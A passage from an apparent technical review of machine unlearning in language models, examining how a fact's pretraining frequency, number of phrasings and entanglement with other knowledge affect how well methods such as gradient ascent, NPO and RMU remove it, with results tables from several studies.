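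They then trained four small models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training text contained biographies of everyone, but questions and answers only about people in the retain set. To answer questions about anyone else, a model had to apply the question-and-answer format to facts that appeared only in biographies. By the end of training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions about people outside the retain set. They learned to answer questions about the high-count group sooner, but final accuracy was similar across the groups. Differences in starting accuracy therefore can't explain much of what happened next, although the models could still have been more confident about some groups than others.

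The unlearning stage used only questions and answers, and removed one attribute at a time. The main method, which the researchers call gradient ascent, includes a retain term, so it is closer to gradient difference. They also kept the ordinary training loss on the words of the forget questions, because unlearning should remove the answer to "Which company did Natalie Schneider work for?" but not the ability to process the question. This also made training more stable.

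For the 20-million-parameter model and the employer attribute, accuracy on the forget questions dropped below 20% in both groups, so a question-only test would have shown almost equal success. The researchers then gave the model the start of a biography and had it continue up to the employer's name. On this test, accuracy was about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from answering questions about either group correctly, but more knowledge about the people who appeared more often remained in the weights.

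A test of stickiness should hold collateral damage fixed, and this comparison comes close, since accuracy on the retain set stayed at 99% or above in both runs. For people the researchers had kept out of unlearning, however, accuracy fell by about 25 points on questions and about 10 points on completing their biographies. Training on questions therefore harmed the model's ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of the underlying facts, even for people it was never meant to affect.

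More of the high-count facts also remained after SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that penalises the average log-probability of the answer's tokens without comparing it with the original model's.

Refusal training was the exception: biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, so the results showed no frequency effect. Krishnan and colleagues point out that the phrase "I don't know" never appeared in the small models' pretraining data, and that the models probably memorised it as a response to the forget questions. If so, refusal training left the facts intact regardless of how often they had appeared in pretraining.

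### Larger models kept more of what they stopped saying

The high-count group was harder to unlearn at all four sizes. Larger models stopped answering the forget questions but could still complete more of the corresponding biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. Krishnan and colleagues take this as a sign that complete removal gets harder with scale.

However, the unlearning settings differed by model size. The steps were two and a half times as large for the two smaller models as for the two bigger ones, and the retain term had a lower weight. Gentler unlearning alone could leave more of the biographies intact in the bigger models, so the effect of size is less certain than the effect of frequency. All four models are also tiny by current standards.

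### Frequency or phrasing

The researchers invented the people and assigned their attributes at random, so those who appeared often in pretraining were no more famous, important or closely connected to the rest of the model's knowledge than those who appeared rarely. Both groups were equally likely to share an employer or a university with somebody else.

But the ten biographies of a high-count person stated the same facts in varied wording. For each attribute in each biography, the researchers chose a sentence template at random from a set of 50. A model was therefore trained on an average of about nine different sentences stating where a high-count person worked, compared with one for a low-count person. High-count facts were both repeated more often and phrased in more ways, and either difference could have made them harder to remove. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers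 would have had to give one group exact duplicates.

### Real facts with real counts

Krishnan and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text, Dolma, is public. They used three sets of facts: countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixed set of Wikipedia questions called ZSRE. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts occur within 200 tokens of each other. They split each set into groups with low, medium and high counts, and tried to remove up to 100 facts from either the low or the high group. They used the medium group as the retain set.

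| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed questions (ZSRE) | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The researchers tested each fact in two ways. They asked the model a paraphrase of the question and scored its answer. They also showed it solved examples, followed by the question with its correct answer, and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

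When removal did similar damage to the model's other abilities, the accuracy of its answers generally fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where accuracy on frequent facts did fall as far, the model could still recognise the correct answers, and its score on the true-or-false test stayed at 99% or above. Both scores fell further for rare facts. Every pair in the true-or-false test was correct, so a model biased towards "True" would score well whether or not it had retained the facts. But that bias should raise the scores for both frequent and rare facts, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

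Under refusal training, OLMo did forget rare facts faster than common ones on both tests, at least for capitals. It had already been through instruction training, which may well have included refusals. That would fit the researchers' explanation of why the small models were an exception.

The counts are imperfect measures of how often a fact appeared. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* falls in the low group, with a count of 128, because the researchers searched for the full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. "Jesus" and "Mary" occur together about 9 million times, but many of those passages presumably aren't about Mary being his mother. Errors like these mix frequent and rare facts within the groups, which would usually make the difference between the groups look smaller.

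The table also contains no evidence of a fixed count above which facts become hard to remove. The typical low-count capital appears far more often than the typical low-count book, but only about a quarter as often as the typical high-count book. The researchers found the effect when they compared facts of the same kind.

The OLMo experiment used real facts, so the high-count capitals differed from the low-count ones in more than frequency. Beijing and Paris are connected to far more of the facts a model learns than Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba. The experiment shows that the pattern from the invented biographies extends to a real pretrained model, but it can't identify the cause.

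### UNLamb and the two ways to fail

For most models, nobody outside the developer can count how often a fact appeared in the pretraining data, so researchers use a public measure of fame instead. Borisiuk and colleagues built their benchmark, UNLamb, from questions based on Wikidata and ranked its 11,600 facts by the average monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. On Llama, gradient ascent removed most of the popular facts, along with more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep. In the same test on Gemma 7B, a Google model, the result looked like the opposite, as gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85.

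The table shows how much each run lowered the ROUGE-L scores when the researchers tried to remove 10% of the facts.

| Model and method | Rare: fall in forget score | Rare: fall in retain score | Popular: fall in forget score | Popular: fall in retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 7B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 7B, RMU | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
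| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Llama 8B, NPO | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, RMU | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Gradient ascent on popular facts hardly changed Gemma, so both those facts and the rest of its knowledge survived. In Llama, it removed the popular facts but also damaged other knowledge. Without the retain scores, popular facts therefore seem almost impossible to remove from Gemma and easy to remove from Llama. Both runs reflect the same kind of trade-off between removing facts and preserving other knowledge. A stronger run on Gemma would presumably have removed more and done more damage, while a weaker run on Llama would presumably have done less of both.

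Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and need more aggressive settings. Their results only partly support this. The two RMU runs on Llama, which did similar damage, fit the claim. But NPO on Llama lowered the forget score by almost four points for each point of damage for both popular and rare facts. And with gradient ascent, using the smallest steps on 15% of the facts, the forget score fell to 0.499 for popular facts but stayed at 0.941 for rare ones. Popular facts therefore don't always need more aggressive settings, though this result doesn't show that they are easier to remove, because retention was also lower in the popular run, at 0.842 compared with 0.985.

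UNLamb shows more clearly which other facts unlearning damages. After gradient ascent on popular facts, Llama's score on other facts about the same subjects fell from 1.000 to 0.318, and its score on facts with the same answers fell from 0.989 to 0.564. After gradient ascent on rare facts, those scores were 0.836 and 0.765. *The Curse of Popularity* (Takahashi, 2024) had earlier reported catastrophic side effects from deleting knowledge about popular entities.

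A developer who checks only general multiple-choice tests could miss almost all of the damage from removing popular facts. The run that reduced Llama's retain score to 0.409 lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 0.670 to 0.659. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo, whose scores on short multiple-choice tests barely changed while it got noticeably worse at answering questions directly.

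UNLamb provides less evidence about scale. The popularity gap was clear only in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the smaller models had never learned the rare facts well. Even after fine-tuning on all the facts, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions scored 0.160 and 0.211 on the rarest tenth, which left little to remove. The researchers also used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

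### What else page views measure

Wikipedia page views are a reasonable stand-in for how often a subject appears in pretraining. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between a subject's Wikipedia popularity and how often it is mentioned in OLMo's training text. Public training collections also resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Researchers can therefore learn something about a model trained on one collection from counts in another.

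Page views are least reliable as a stand-in for pretraining frequency when facts are rare. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* describes outside measures of popularity as unreliable in the long tail. Page views are also counted per subject, while unlearning targets individual facts, so the capital of France and the most obscure detail about France are rated equally popular. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question entity and the answer entity appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer predicted whether the model would answer correctly. UNLamb gives hassium's atomic number, 108, as an example of a rare fact. Few people may look up hassium, but its atomic number appears in every complete periodic table.

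The larger problem, which even a perfect estimate of frequency wouldn't solve, is that popular facts have other properties that could make them hard to remove. One is how well the model knew the fact to begin with. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured how familiar 22 models were with the names of entities, using the average log-probability each model gave to the tokens of a name. The rank correlation between this measure and page views averaged 0.70 across the models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. UNLamb tested knowledge of facts rather than familiarity with names, and it also found a gap. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the rarest 15%.

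That gap also means that the experiment compares facts learned at different stages of training, as well as facts of different popularity. Llama learned most of the rare facts in the fine-tuning just before unlearning, but had known many of the popular ones since pretraining. The fine-tuning didn't even out the starting points in Gemma, which still scored 0.91 on popular facts and 0.46 on rare ones before unlearning.

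Popular facts also tend to be more entangled with other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) defines a popular fact as one whose object, such as Paris in the fact about France's capital, appears in many other facts. This measure agreed with Wikipedia frequency and page views. When the researchers updated facts by fine-tuning, changes to popular facts caused more errors elsewhere, and similar wording between facts didn't explain the effect. Models were also more likely to lose a correct answer when nearby facts changed if that answer was tied to popular knowledge.

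That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that fine-tuning did less damage to the facts a model knew best. Both can be true if a popular fact is individually stronger but has many more neighbours through which damage can reach it. If so, a single popularity score can combine one property that protects a fact with another that exposes it to damage.

The remaining complication is that a fact found in a million documents has had many authors, so it will usually appear in many different wordings. Borisiuk and colleagues attribute the resistance of popular facts to redundant encoding across pretraining documents, but their experiments don't vary redundancy separately from popularity.

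There is therefore fairly good evidence that frequent facts are harder to remove, but little evidence that repetition itself is the cause. Of these experiments, only those with invented biographies remove the effects of fame and entanglement, and they do not control for phrasing.

### Setting the strength of unlearning by popularity

Popularity could help a developer choose a removal method or step size if popular facts respond differently, even if popularity doesn't cause the difference. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend gradient ascent for rare facts and NPO for popular ones when removing 10% of their benchmark. When removing 15%, they recommend gradient difference for rare facts and gradient ascent for popular ones. The advice for popular facts changes when the forget set grows by about 590 facts, which suggests that it depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

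They also suggest that future methods could set the step size automatically according to popularity, but their results show that this would be hard to do with one rule. Gradient ascent with the standard step size was already too strong for popular facts on Llama but barely affected them on Gemma. The rule would therefore have to make the steps for popular facts smaller on Llama and larger on Gemma.

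## How many ways a fact was phrased

A fact can appear a thousand times in pretraining text because a thousand websites copied one sentence, or because a thousand people wrote it in their own words. Its frequency is the same in both cases, but its redundancy across phrasings, the number of differently worded statements of the fact, is high only in the second. Krishnan and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies varied frequency and redundancy at the same time.

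Phrasing a fact in many ways in the training data could make it harder or easier to unlearn. The model might learn many ways to retrieve the fact, all of which unlearning would have to block. Or it might store the fact once, in a form it uses to answer every question about it, so that unlearning could remove the fact for all questions by changing it in one place.

### One biography or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied how the phrasing of facts affects their storage. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger "had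 a professional role at Meta Platforms", and the matching question is which company she worked for.

When each person had a single biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. When continuing a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the person's name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large, which saw every biography 1,350 times, had the same problem.

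Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies. They call this knowledge augmentation, and it included rewording the sentences and shuffling their order.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in random orders | 70% |
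| Five, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

All of these models trained for 80,000 steps, so each person came up about 540 times in every version. For each person, a model trained on either one biography about 540 times or five biographies about 108 times each. The large gain in accuracy therefore came from the variety of the text.

### How a fact becomes attached to a name

To find out why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and looked for the facts in their hidden states. They fed in a biography, stopped just before each attribute, and trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from the hidden state at that point. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the token immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The person's name alone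 wasn't enough to retrieve the employer, and the model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta".

In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier could predict nearly all the attributes before the first one appeared, when the model had seen little more than the name. Shuffling probably helps because it makes the other attributes unreliable cues. If the birth date sometimes comes after the employer, the model can't always use it to predict the employer, but the name is always there. In a second test, the researchers gave the models only a name. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's attributes then closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions.

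How a model stores facts about one person also depends on how the training text describes other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, with five varied biographies each, to the training text. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though those people still had one biography each and the fine-tuning questions were all about the new group. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The model seems to learn from the new group to associate facts with names, and then to store the original group's facts in the same way.

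Including questions in the training text can have much the same effect as varied phrasing. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Krishnan and colleagues also included questions in their training text, which probably explains why their models could answer questions about people with a single biography.

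Allen-Zhu and Li's results make it plausible that unlearning would affect the two kinds of storage differently, though they didn't try to remove anything. A model can use a fact attached to a name to answer many different questions, so an update that weakens the link could affect all of those answers. If the model can reach a fact only by reciting a particular text, the fact might survive unlearning that uses only questions.

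### Ten copies of a passage or ten rewordings

Repeating a fact strengthens a model's knowledge of it, but some of the gain then fades. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in OLMo in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining from published, partly trained versions of the model and added 120 invented passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, forty appeared ten times in different wording, and forty appeared once. The repeated passages appeared every 100 training steps. Pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps without any of the passages.

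After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to the final phrase of each test sentence. Some test sentences came directly from the passages, some were reworded, and others required the model to combine several statements. The log-probability jumped each time a passage appeared, then gradually sank. Repeating a passage verbatim produced higher peaks than rewording it, even on the reworded test sentences. But the gain from verbatim repetition also faded faster, and the two groups had reached similar levels by the end.

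To compare rates of forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that the model still had $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the correct phrase. $R$ is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it was before it saw the passage. Between two later times, the share fell by approximately

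$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but it is strictly a logarithmic decay, because the share falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time. The constant $a$ is the rate of forgetting. If $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is quick at first and then very slow.

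Partway through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on sentences taken directly from the passages was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after rewordings. On reworded sentences, the rates were 0.25 and 0.23. These differences were modest and didn't appear everywhere. Late in pretraining, the two rates on reworded sentences were equal. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the rate at one stage was higher after rewordings (0.26) than after identical copies (0.22).

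Batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each step, also affected forgetting. When the researchers cut it from 2,048 to 128, the 7-billion-parameter model generally forgot faster. In the version from partway through pretraining, the forgetting rate measured on reworded sentences after training on identical copies rose from 0.25 to 0.29. Training on reworded versions also lost most of its advantage over training on identical copies.

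Chang and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate how much further training would wipe out the gain completely. For sentences taken directly from the copied passages, the estimates were about 105 billion tokens with large batches and 2.8 billion with small ones. This 37-fold difference overstates the effect, because a large batch contains 16 times as much text. Measured in training steps, the difference is only a little more than twofold. The large-batch estimate also goes far beyond the data, which covered about 6 billion tokens after the last appearance of a passage.

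### Why repetition alone doesn't settle it

These results suggest that how well a model retains a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears. A passage has to come back before the previous gain has faded, so ten appearances close together aren't equivalent to ten spread over the whole of pretraining. Chang and colleagues suggest that if the gap between appearances is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. The peak is also a poor guide to how much the model will retain, since identical copies gave a higher peak than rewordings but ended up no better.

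However, the experiment measured accidental loss rather than deletion. Even for accidental loss, the evidence that varied wording protects a fact is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found no clear benefit from varied examples of the fact itself.

### Unlearning after one phrasing or three

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, by Ruihan Wu, Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri, tests how the number of phrasings affects deliberate deletion. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, on invented facts. One dataset, Eval-DU+, has 862 facts about the lives and family ties of 100 people. The other, TOFU+, extends the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. GPT-4o wrote the alternative phrasings, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" for "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father".

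The experiment used four versions of the training data. In the first, every fact had one phrasing. In the second, only facts in the forget set had three phrasings each. In the third, only facts in the retain set did, and in the fourth, every fact did.

The researchers then tried to remove the forget set with gradient ascent and with task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. Both methods used either one or three wordings per fact, all absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct completion of yet another wording.

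They divided the forget and retain scores by their starting values, then computed the area under each trade-off curve. An area of 0.5 means the model lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a larger area means the unlearning was more selective. The table averages the areas over the four combinations of method and number of unlearning phrasings.

| Model and dataset | One phrasing for every fact | Three for forget set only | Three for retain set only | Three for every fact |
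|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Extra phrasings of the forget set made unlearning harder in 19 of the 20 individual comparisons behind these averages. Extra phrasings of the retain set made it easier in 19, with one tie, and extra phrasings of everything helped in 18, with two ties. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried gradient difference on Llama. The effects are quite consistent in direction, although most are small.

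### How all three results can be true

The area compares how fast the model loses the two kinds of knowledge, and extra phrasings can slow down either loss. So the first and third results don't necessarily conflict, even though the forget set has three phrasings in both.

Suppose that unlearning shrinks the forget score at a constant rate $f$ and the retain score at a lower rate $r$. After $t$ steps, shares of $e^{-ft}$ and $e^{-rt}$ remain. At any point on the trade-off curve, the share of retained knowledge is then the remaining share of forget knowledge raised to the power $r/f$, and the area under the curve is

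$$\frac{f}{f+r}.$$

When the two rates are equal, the area is 0.5. Suppose the rates are 10% per step for the forget set and 6% for the retain set when every fact has one phrasing. Suppose also that three phrasings slow the loss of a targeted fact by a tenth, to 9%, and that of a retained fact by a fifth, to 4.8%. These numbers are made up, but they give much the same pattern as the experiment.

| Facts with three phrasings | Forget rate | Retain rate | Retained knowledge left when half the forget knowledge is gone | Area |
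|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 66% | 0.63 |
| Forget set only | 9% | 6% | 63% | 0.60 |
| Retain set only | 10% | 4.8% | 72% | 0.68 |
| Every fact | 9% | 4.8% | 69% | 0.65 |

In this example, more phrasings make each fact harder to remove. Phrasing every fact three ways still helps, because it protects the retained facts proportionally more than the targeted ones. Something similar may happen in practice, because unlearning acts directly on the targeted facts and harms the retained facts only through side effects. A few extra phrasings might protect a fact better against side effects than against direct removal.

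The example doesn't explain all the results. For Llama on Eval-DU+, extra phrasings of the forget set lowered the area by about 0.04, and extra phrasings of the retain set raised it by only about 0.01. Together, these effects should have made unlearning less selective, but the model trained on three phrasings of both sets scored higher than the one trained on single phrasings. In all five rows of the results, the score for extra phrasings of both sets, shown in the last column, is slightly higher than the two separate effects would predict.

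The researchers suggest that paraphrased training data lead a model to store facts in a more organised way, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and that unlearning can target organised facts more precisely. This may explain the difference, and it would also fit the finding that varied biographies of some people change how a model stores facts about others. But the unexplained gains are at most about 0.04, and the researchers didn't examine how their models stored the facts.

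Dividing by the starting scores also hides how much those scores differed. On Eval-DU+, Llama gave the correct completion of an unfamiliar wording an average probability of 0.47 after training on one phrasing and 0.68 after training on three, so extra phrasings left more to remove. When unlearning had lowered the forget score to 0.1, the average retain score was 0.17 with one phrasing for every fact and 0.19 with three. It was 0.12 when only the forget set had three phrasings, and 0.24 when only the retain set did. By this measure, phrasing every fact three ways made little difference, but adding phrasings to only one of the sets still had a clear effect.

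An earlier version of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, from June 2025, has some less consistent results. It includes Llama3-8B, for which three phrasings of every fact lowered the normalised area in three of six comparisons. It also tests unlearning with data that contain the exact training text. With gradient ascent on TOFU+, the area measured on that text was 0.90 for one phrasing and 0.78 for three. This fits the idea that a fact with only one wording is easy to erase if the developer has that wording, though on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B the area was slightly higher with three phrasings.

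### Extra phrasings were also extra exposures

The main weakness of these experiments is that they don't separate the effect of varied phrasing from the effect of repetition. According to the appendix, every version used the same number of passes through the training data, five for Llama and eight for Gemma. Llama was therefore trained on a fact 5 times if it had one phrasing and 15 times if it had three. For Gemma, the numbers were 8 and 24. No run repeated a single phrasing 15 or 24 times for comparison.

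Paraphrased facts could thus be harder to remove because the model saw them more often, and the researchers describe this part of their work as a study of frequency. Giving every fact three phrasings also tripled the amount of fine-tuning, which might change how a model responds to unlearning regardless of wording. To isolate the effect of phrasing, researchers would need to keep the number of exposures fixed, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and then test unlearning.

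The experiments also differ greatly from the way a model learns a famous fact. The models learned the facts in fine-tuning, usually from sentences that each stated a single fact, and three phrasings are far fewer than the ways people have written that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers expect their findings to extend to pretraining but haven't tested this.

If these results do extend, the most relevant one for popular facts is probably the one in which only the forget set had extra phrasings. Some facts are phrased in more ways than others in real pretraining text, so a developer who tries to remove a popular fact usually has to protect many facts with fewer phrasings. The researchers recommend paraphrasing fine-tuning data in general, to make later unlearning more selective. That would avoid the imbalance within the new data, but it would not fix the imbalance a model has already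 learned from pretraining.

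## How far a fact is bound up with other knowledge

In the experiments on phrasing, most facts had their own sentence, which is rare in ordinary text. A biography gives a person's birthplace, job and children within a few lines, and a novel conveys thousands of facts about its characters in one long story. Removing one of these facts may therefore disturb the others, regardless of how often or in how many ways the text states it.

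Researchers use "entanglement" for three kinds of connection between knowledge to be removed and knowledge to be kept. Two facts are textually entangled if they appear in the same passage or story. They are representationally entangled if the model relies on the same hidden-state features or weights for both. They are inferentially entangled if one follows from the other, possibly in combination with other facts.

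Each kind of connection can occur without the others. Richard Perry, one of the invented people in Eval-DU+, is an airline pilot born in Maryland. One passage gives both facts, but neither implies the other. Two facts from different documents can imply a third that neither document contains. A model might represent biology and medicine in similar ways even if no passage in its training text covers both.

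### Taking one fact out of a passage

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* also fine-tuned models on passages that combined all the facts about one person. In one passage, a single sentence names Richard Perry's wife and all four of his children. Each passage came in three paraphrased versions. The researchers then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts out of the 862 in Eval-DU+, so the models had to retain most of the facts in a typical passage.

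They compared this with two easier tasks. In one, they removed every fact about ten people, so the forget set consisted of whole passages. In the other, they retrained the models on passages that stated each fact in a separate sentence, then removed scattered facts as before. For TOFU+, they merged the twenty questions about each author into one question with a long answer, and removed either 40 scattered facts or all 40 facts about two authors.

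The table gives the area under the trade-off curve, averaged as before. The first column repeats the earlier results for facts that were each learned separately, in three phrasings.

| Model and dataset | Facts learned separately | Scattered facts from mixed passages | Whole passages | Scattered facts from passages with separate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
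| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

At an area of 0.65, retained knowledge fades about half as fast as the target, if both fade at constant rates. With mixed passages, the areas were all close to 0.5, where both fade equally fast, and two were slightly below it, so unlearning was hardly selective.

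Explicitly protecting the retained facts didn't solve the problem. Gradient difference trains on retained facts throughout, but on Llama its areas for mixed passages were still only 0.52 to 0.56 on Eval-DU+ and about 0.47 on TOFU+. The same method reached 0.65 and 0.73 when it removed whole authors from TOFU+. The retain term apparently helped much more when the forget set followed the boundaries between passages.

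The advantage of removing whole passages is less certain than the advantage of giving each fact its own sentence, because the comparison uses different sets of facts and, on Eval-DU+, the result depends on the measure. When unlearning had lowered Llama's forget score to 0.1, the average retain score was about 0.13 both for whole passages and for scattered facts from mixed passages. It was 0.21 when each fact had its own sentence.

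Those passages also describe one person at a time, so sharing a passage can't be the whole problem, and the wording matters too. A sentence naming four children uses the word "father" once for four facts, which may lead the model to learn them together. Alternatively, updates might transfer better with single-fact sentences because they look more like the sentences used for unlearning and testing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

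The researchers suggest that the model learns the facts in a mixed passage in a strongly correlated way. They point to Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that, after training on varied biographies, a person's name alone can bring up all of that person's attributes. An update that weakens the model's response to the name would then affect all of those attributes. If so, facts that are entangled in the training text also become entangled in the model's representations, though the researchers didn't examine the hidden states to check.

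They recommend keeping facts that someone may later want removed separate from facts that should stay. They acknowledge that this is hard to plan, since nobody can know before training which facts people will want removed. One celebrity may want a model to forget the family details in a Wikipedia article, while another is happy for them to stay.

### Removing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early and well-known attempt at unlearning, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent on the text of the books didn't give promising results, and they explain why with two examples.

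In one example, Harry introduces himself by saying "My name is Harry". Making the model less likely to predict "Harry" there would mostly damage its understanding of how people introduce themselves. Predicting most of the words in a novel takes knowledge of English rather than of the plot, so a method that penalises every correct prediction would damage the model's English as well as its knowledge of the plot. In another example, a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the model gave almost all the probability for the next word to "Ron" or "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Ron" would take many training steps, and "Hermione" would then replace it.

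Eldan and Russinovich instead tried to estimate what a model that had never read the books would have predicted at each point. They did this in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for tokens whose scores rose. If $v_{\text{base}}$ holds the original model's scores for every possible next token and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ holds the copy's scores, the generic prediction is the token with the highest score in

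$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{base}}).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method lowers the scores only of tokens that the extra training favoured. The constant $\alpha$, set to 5, controls how much they fall. The method fails for Ron and Hermione if the extra training makes the copy more accurate about the scene but only swaps the order of the two names, because one of them then keeps its high score.

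For the second estimate, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and a generic replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They combined the two estimates into generic predictions, then fine-tuned the model on the original text with those predictions as the correct answers. The fine-tuning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for pretraining.

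At first the removal seemed to work. A score for familiarity with the books, based on how the model completed 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general tests fell only a little, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on the commonsense test HellaSwag. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it placed the school in a made-up series. Eldan and Russinovich attributed such leaks to text about the Harry Potter world that their forget set didn't cover. They also warned that removing the novels might go too far and remove what the model had learned from the Wikipedia article about them.

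They released the model so that others could test it, and later results were much less favourable. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), the model's familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's, but the two did about equally well on trivia about the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily gave correct facts about the main characters when the questions were asked in a different form. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concluded that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported.

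The familiarity score measures how a model continues text from the story, which is what the fine-tuning changed. Trivia questions draw on the same facts in a different way. The model had therefore mostly stopped continuing the story, but many of the story's facts remained available.

Entanglement is only one possible reason. The Harry Potter books are also among the most discussed in the world, so facts about them appear often and in many phrasings. The books may even be an easy case in one respect. Eldan and Russinovich note that invented names such as "Quidditch" make it easier to find what needs changing, and that textbooks and other non-fiction have far fewer such names.

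### Facts that belong to both sets

Removing a document doesn't always mean removing every fact in it. If a newspaper withdraws its report of an earthquake, a model can still legitimately know about the earthquake from other sources. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test whether unlearning methods can remove the facts found only in the removed documents while keeping those that also appear elsewhere.

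Researchers invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents. The other sixty are divided among the documents, so that each has twelve professors found nowhere else. The task is to remove one document from a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on all five. An ideal method would remove the model's knowledge of the twelve professors unique to that document and preserve its knowledge of the others. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on only the other four documents.

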